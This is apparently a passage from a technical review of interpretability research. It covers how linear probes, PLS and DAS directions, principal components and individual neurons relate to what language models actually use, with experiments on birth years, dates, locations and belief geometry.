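Beliefs about continuous quantities can follow a curve instead of a straight line. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to match the distribution's mean and spread. As the mean increased from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a curve. Linear probes identified which of nine means the numbers came from with an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.99, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the range, so the direction it found did not work for the whole range.

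*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses training text that is closer to ordinary language but still has a known hidden state. Jerpelea generated the text with Gemma-2-2B, adding one of eight directions to the model's activations at each token. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on about 102 million tokens of this text and computed the ideal beliefs from the known rules.

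The best probe on the new model's full activations reached an R² of 0.49. The state it rated most probable was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal predictor and 12.5% for guessing. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the probe's score therefore comes from recognising the active direction in recent text, and the remaining 0.08 seems to reflect knowledge of the ring.

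The ring was also hard to find by looking at variance. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each of the eight states, using only tokens before the first switch so that the previous state could not affect them. The first two principal components of these averages showed no clear ring. A direct search for a ring pattern found one that explained 38% of the variance among the averages, the most of any of the 2,520 possible orderings. The mean over those orderings is necessarily 2/7, or about 29%, so the effect is modest. Jerpelea suggests that the ring is weak because the planted variable contributes little to prediction and ordinary language takes up most of the activation.

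For ordinary text, researchers have no ideal belief to compare with the model's. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. Linear probes on activations from the story alone predicted these ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes could therefore read the model's later judgement in advance, but this doesn't show that the judgement matches an ideal belief. The researchers also drew two-dimensional maps of the emotions, but they chose the number of dimensions themselves, so the maps don't show how many the model uses.

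In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, the shapes that beliefs about a few hidden states would form. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed a test of whether position within the shape predicts the next token better than the best single feature does. None of the three control groups, made from randomly chosen features, passed. This is weak evidence because there were so few controls. If the five passes had fallen at random among the 16 groups, all three controls would have failed 29% of the time. Only one of the five groups, which seems to distinguish first, second and third person, also had a positive result when Levinson edited the activations. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary.

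## Editing along a few directions, and the spread over neurons

A linear probe can succeed on directions that the model never uses. Suppose two entries of an activation encode a person's birth year, the first exactly and the second with some noise, and the later layers use only the second. A probe would put all its weight on the first entry. Deleting that entry would ruin the probe but leave the model's answers unchanged.

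Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, argue that such mismatches should be common, because the best direction for a probe and the direction that most affects the output come from different quantities:

$$u_{\text{probe}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}c, \qquad u_{\text{used}} = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} u^\top G u, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top]$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and *c* is their covariance with the feature, so the probe's direction depends only on the statistics of one layer. The gradient ∇*f* describes how the model's output *f* responds to small changes in the activation, and this response depends on all later layers.

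To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change an activation while the model runs and let the remaining layers process the result. They can add a multiple of the direction, delete the activation's component along it, or replace that component with the one from another input. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tests deletion in Llama-3.1 70B and also the reverse, keeping only a small subspace. It compares both tests with random subspaces of equal size, because a large enough change in any direction can disturb a model. Other tests, such as remove-and-retrain on Othello boards, delete directions from stored activations and fit new probes. No later layer processes those altered activations, so these tests measure only what else probes can read.

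### Patching along single PLS directions

Heinzerling and Inui tested whether the PLS directions that predict numeric properties also control a model's answers.

1. They took one direction at a time and added it to the activations of 100 held-out entities, using 80 different weights. The weights were meant to cover the range that occurs naturally along that direction.
2. They applied each edit at five consecutive layers, centred 30% of the way through the model, and at up to four tokens around the end of the name. Later layers can partly undo an edit made in only one place.
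3. They computed the Spearman correlation between the weight and the model's answer.

The table shows some of the birth years Llama-2-13B gave for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902. The weights run from −1 to 1.

| PLS direction | −1 | −0.2 | Unedited | +0.5 | +1 | Correlation, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1815 | 1882 | 1902 | 1932 | 1941 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1940 | 1955 | 0.87 |
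| 3 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1935 | 1980 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1858 | 1887 | 1902 | 1958 | 1980 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1880 | 1882 | 1902 | 1964 | 2012 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1906 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 | 1929 | 0.39 |

The fifth direction PLS found gives the most orderly control. The first gives less regular control than its correlation suggests, since some intermediate negative weights give 1619.

Edits can set a value imprecisely even when the correlation is high. For the German town of Zittau, the correlation between weight and stated population is 0.98, but the smallest upward edit listed raises the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and the largest raises it to 7.5 billion.

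Across the held-out entities, Llama-2-13B's average correlation was 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. How well a probe predicts a property is a poor guide to how well an edit controls it. Elevation was the easiest of the four to edit even though it was by far the hardest to predict from the activations, and longitude was the hardest to edit even though it was much easier to predict than elevation.

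The edits also changed answers about other properties. Edits along a birth-year direction also changed the stated death year, with a correlation of 0.68, which is partly reasonable because people born later tend to die later. But the side effects were large for other properties too. In Llama-2-7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others, and in Llama-2-13B the averages were 0.85 and 0.58. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model represents small and large numbers in a shared subspace and converts them into years or metres depending on the question. A "birth-year direction" may therefore partly be a direction for numbers in general.

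### Why several directions can move one answer

Several working directions might seem to show that the birth year occupies several dimensions, but they would also appear if the later layers read the year from a single weighted sum. Let *h* be the activation and *b* the direction of that sum. Adding a multiple α of a direction *u* changes the sum by

$$b^\top(h + \alpha u) - b^\top h = \alpha\, b^\top u$$

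Editing along any direction that is not perpendicular to *b* changes the answer. If *b* were spread equally over six perpendicular directions, each would have a cosine of 0.41 with *b*. A random direction in Llama-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.014 with *b*, so each of the six would have roughly 30 times the effect of a random direction.

A single sum doesn't explain the whole Popper example. Edits along the fifth direction move the year both ways. Edits along the second direction raise it to 1955, but even the strongest negative edit leaves it at 1902. If both directions only shifted the same sum, a strong negative edit along the second should also lower the year. The second direction probably also changes something else, or the model's response depends on more than one sum.

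Heinzerling and Inui acknowledge that editing one direction at a time is probably too simple. Editing in a straight line can also move activations off the curve on which a model represents a feature. Goodfire's *manifold steering*, an interactive demonstration, lets users move Llama's activations for days of the week along a straight line or around the circle the days form. Moving around the circle shifts the predicted probability cleanly from one day to the next.

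### Edits that affect comparisons, countries and tense

El-Shangiti and colleagues extended the PLS edits to questions such as whether one person was born before another. They shifted the second person's activations along the first PLS direction and left the first person's unchanged. In Llama-3-8B, this changed answers about birth and death years more often than a shift along a random direction did, and the birth-year result also held in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The advantage was small for latitude, which Llama-3-8B compares barely better than chance. In all three models, the effect disappeared about halfway through the layers, perhaps because the model had already passed the information on to other tokens.

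The study counts every changed answer, whichever way it changes, so a direction that merely disrupted the model could also score well. A stronger test would check that a later birth year for the second person produces more "yes" answers.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues. They used probes for latitude and longitude to push a city's activation towards or away from its correct position, then asked the model which country the city was in. Pushing it away made the answers much worse, while pushing it towards helped only slightly. Moving an activation along the probes' directions therefore affects the model's answers about a city, but this doesn't show that the model uses coordinates. If the latitude probe had merely assigned a latitude to each country label, moving an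 activation along its direction would disturb those labels too.

Swapping gives a more specific test, because it replaces one realistic value with another. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace such that swapping its contents between two inputs has the intended effect on the output. In OLMo2-7B, swapping a single dimension between prompts with different years shifted the tense of the continuation, while swapping a random dimension had no systematic effect. Choosing a tense requires only a rough division of years into past and future, so this dimension may not encode the exact year.

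### When deleting a probe's directions changes nothing

Fadnavis and colleagues found that a linear probe can read a date accurately from directions that the model barely uses to answer questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?". In layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, a probe for a date's position in the year had an R² of 0.981, but deleting the probe's directions lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, about as much as deleting random ones. They then used a version of DAS to find the four dimensions that the answers depend on most. Deleting those reduced accuracy from 42% to zero.

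| Task, Gemma 2 2B | Change after deleting probe directions | Change after deleting DAS directions |
|---|---|---|
| Days between dates | −0.6 points | −42 points |
| Distance on a number line | +6 points | −20 points |
| Single-digit addition | 0 points | −68 points |

The probe and DAS subspaces for dates meet at an average angle of 88 degrees. Random two-dimensional subspaces of a 2,304-dimensional space also meet at about 88 degrees, so the probe subspace is no closer to the DAS subspace than a random one would be.

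The result is weaker evidence against world-state probes than it first appears, because the question contains the dates, whereas a question about a city does not contain its latitude. The activations for 12 month names can differ in up to 11 dimensions, so after two or even four are deleted, later layers can still use the others to tell March from June. A probe also reached an R² of 0.956 on an untrained Pythia 1.4B, which suggests that it was mostly reading the input.

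It is also unclear what the DAS subspace contains. The sparse autoencoder features closest to it at layer 1 respond to forms of "to be", which are part of the question's grammar. Deleting the subspace raised the loss by 69, whereas guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 12.5 per token. Such a large increase suggests that the deletion disrupts how the model processes the question instead of just hiding a date. However, accuracy on 240 prompts unrelated to the calendar fell by only about 3 points on average, so the disruption is fairly specific to this kind of question.

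Hernandez and Andreas got a very different result when they deleted small subspaces from BERT's last layer. They found three dimensions that distinguish kinds of verb and four that distinguish kinds of noun, such as singular and plural. Deleting the noun dimensions made BERT less likely to predict a noun that agreed with the verb, but had little effect on its verb predictions. Deleting the verb dimensions mainly affected verb predictions instead. BERT still predicted nouns in the subject position, giving them a total probability of 0.82, compared with 0.85 before the deletion.

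The choice of layer may explain much of the difference. After its last layer, BERT has only the output step left, so it has little opportunity to recover deleted information from elsewhere, whereas Gemma still has more than 20 layers after layer 1 in which to recover it.

### Deleting everything but the leading components

The variance ranking also needs testing by intervention, because a component can vary greatly without affecting the output much. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, replaced GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 with their leading principal components. The table shows the effect on perplexity, a measure of prediction error that equals N when a model guesses uniformly among N options.

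| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Even the last 0.1% of the variance seems to matter a great deal. Salfati explains this by saying that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. But Salfati also reports that sensitivity is roughly uniform across directions. If so, importance would be just as concentrated as variance, and keeping 99.9% of the variance should do little harm.

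The huge activation at the first token probably explains much of this puzzle. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In GPT-2, its share falls from 97% to 4% when they leave out the first token of each text. If the first component held 97% of the variance in Salfati's experiment, the 1% lost with 64 components would be a third of the remaining variance. The 0.1% lost with 256 components would still be about 3% of that remainder, and errors can build up when six blocks in a row lose information.

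Leaving out the first token doesn't solve the problem in every model. The first component's share falls from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, and it stays above 99% in Qwen2.5-7B. Deleting this component from models where it still dominates would mostly test the role of their extreme activations, which help control attention, and would reveal little about how they represent places or dates.

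Delisle and Tan also show that deleting a feature can be misleading about which directions matter. In several models, the sparse autoencoder features whose removal did the most damage were partly aligned with the first component. But removing only the part of each feature perpendicular to that component did 88% to 100% as much damage. The autoencoder had built the first component from many features whose perpendicular parts cancelled out, so deleting one feature left the others' parts no longer cancelling. Most of these features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder.

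Fadnavis and colleagues report that deleting four dimensions lowered performance on the calendar task by 5 to 18.5 percentage points, whether those dimensions were the top four components or were chosen by either of two other methods. They also report that deleting the date probe's directions had almost no effect. No one appears to have run the corresponding test for recalled facts, which would be to delete the top dozen components from a city's activations and then ask the model where the city is.

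### Space and time neurons

To test whether Llama-2 uses its place and date features, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual MLP neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. One such neuron, in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books, compared with about 0.89 for the full probe, as calculated from its R². The labels helped to select this neuron, but its weights come entirely from the model's ordinary training.

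To see whether the neuron affects predictions, they gave the model prompts ending in "was written in 19" for a famous song, film and book, so that the next token would indicate the decade. They then fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values on every token. This alone changed the predicted decade for all three works. For comparison, they ran the same test on nine other neurons from that layer.

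They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten Wikipedia passages where each change most increased the loss. For one space neuron, all ten passages concern climate, and seven name the Köppen climate classification. In the worst case, the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its original value. This is consistent with the neuron encoding location, since climate depends strongly on latitude. For the other space neuron, the correct token in seven of the ten passages is "Europe" or part of the name of a European region, so this neuron might instead encode which continent a place is in.

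The evidence from zeroing the layer 19 time neuron is weaker. Only two of the ten passages stop in the middle of a year, and most of the others involve song and album titles. The probability of the correct token never fell below about a third of its original value. Lists of the worst cases also omit the average effect, which could be very small if other neurons carry the same information.

### Few dimensions, many coordinates

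Hernandez and Andreas looked for a similarly small set of neurons in BERT and did not find one. They started with a 10-dimensional probe for parts of speech, then repeatedly zeroed the neuron whose removal reduced the probe's accuracy least. The probe needed more than half of the activation's 768 neurons to stay within 0.05 of its best accuracy, although fewer than ten dimensions were enough at most layers when each direction could combine neurons freely. The neuron count is only an upper limit on how many are needed, because removing neurons one by one can miss a smaller set, and they did not retrain the probe along the way.

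A single direction can involve nearly every coordinate. In a random direction, the largest tenth of the entries account for only about 44% of the squared length, and the largest half for about 93%. Needing more than half of BERT's entries is therefore roughly what we would expect if the part-of-speech directions had no special relationship to individual coordinates.

The Llama-2 result is compatible with this because the neurons there are MLP units, not single entries of the activation. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of all 4,096 entries, so it can align with a feature spread across all of them. It then adds its output back along a fixed direction, which also has 4,096 entries. Fixing the time neuron's value therefore edits the activation along one direction at each token, much like a PLS patch, and many other neurons may write along similar directions.
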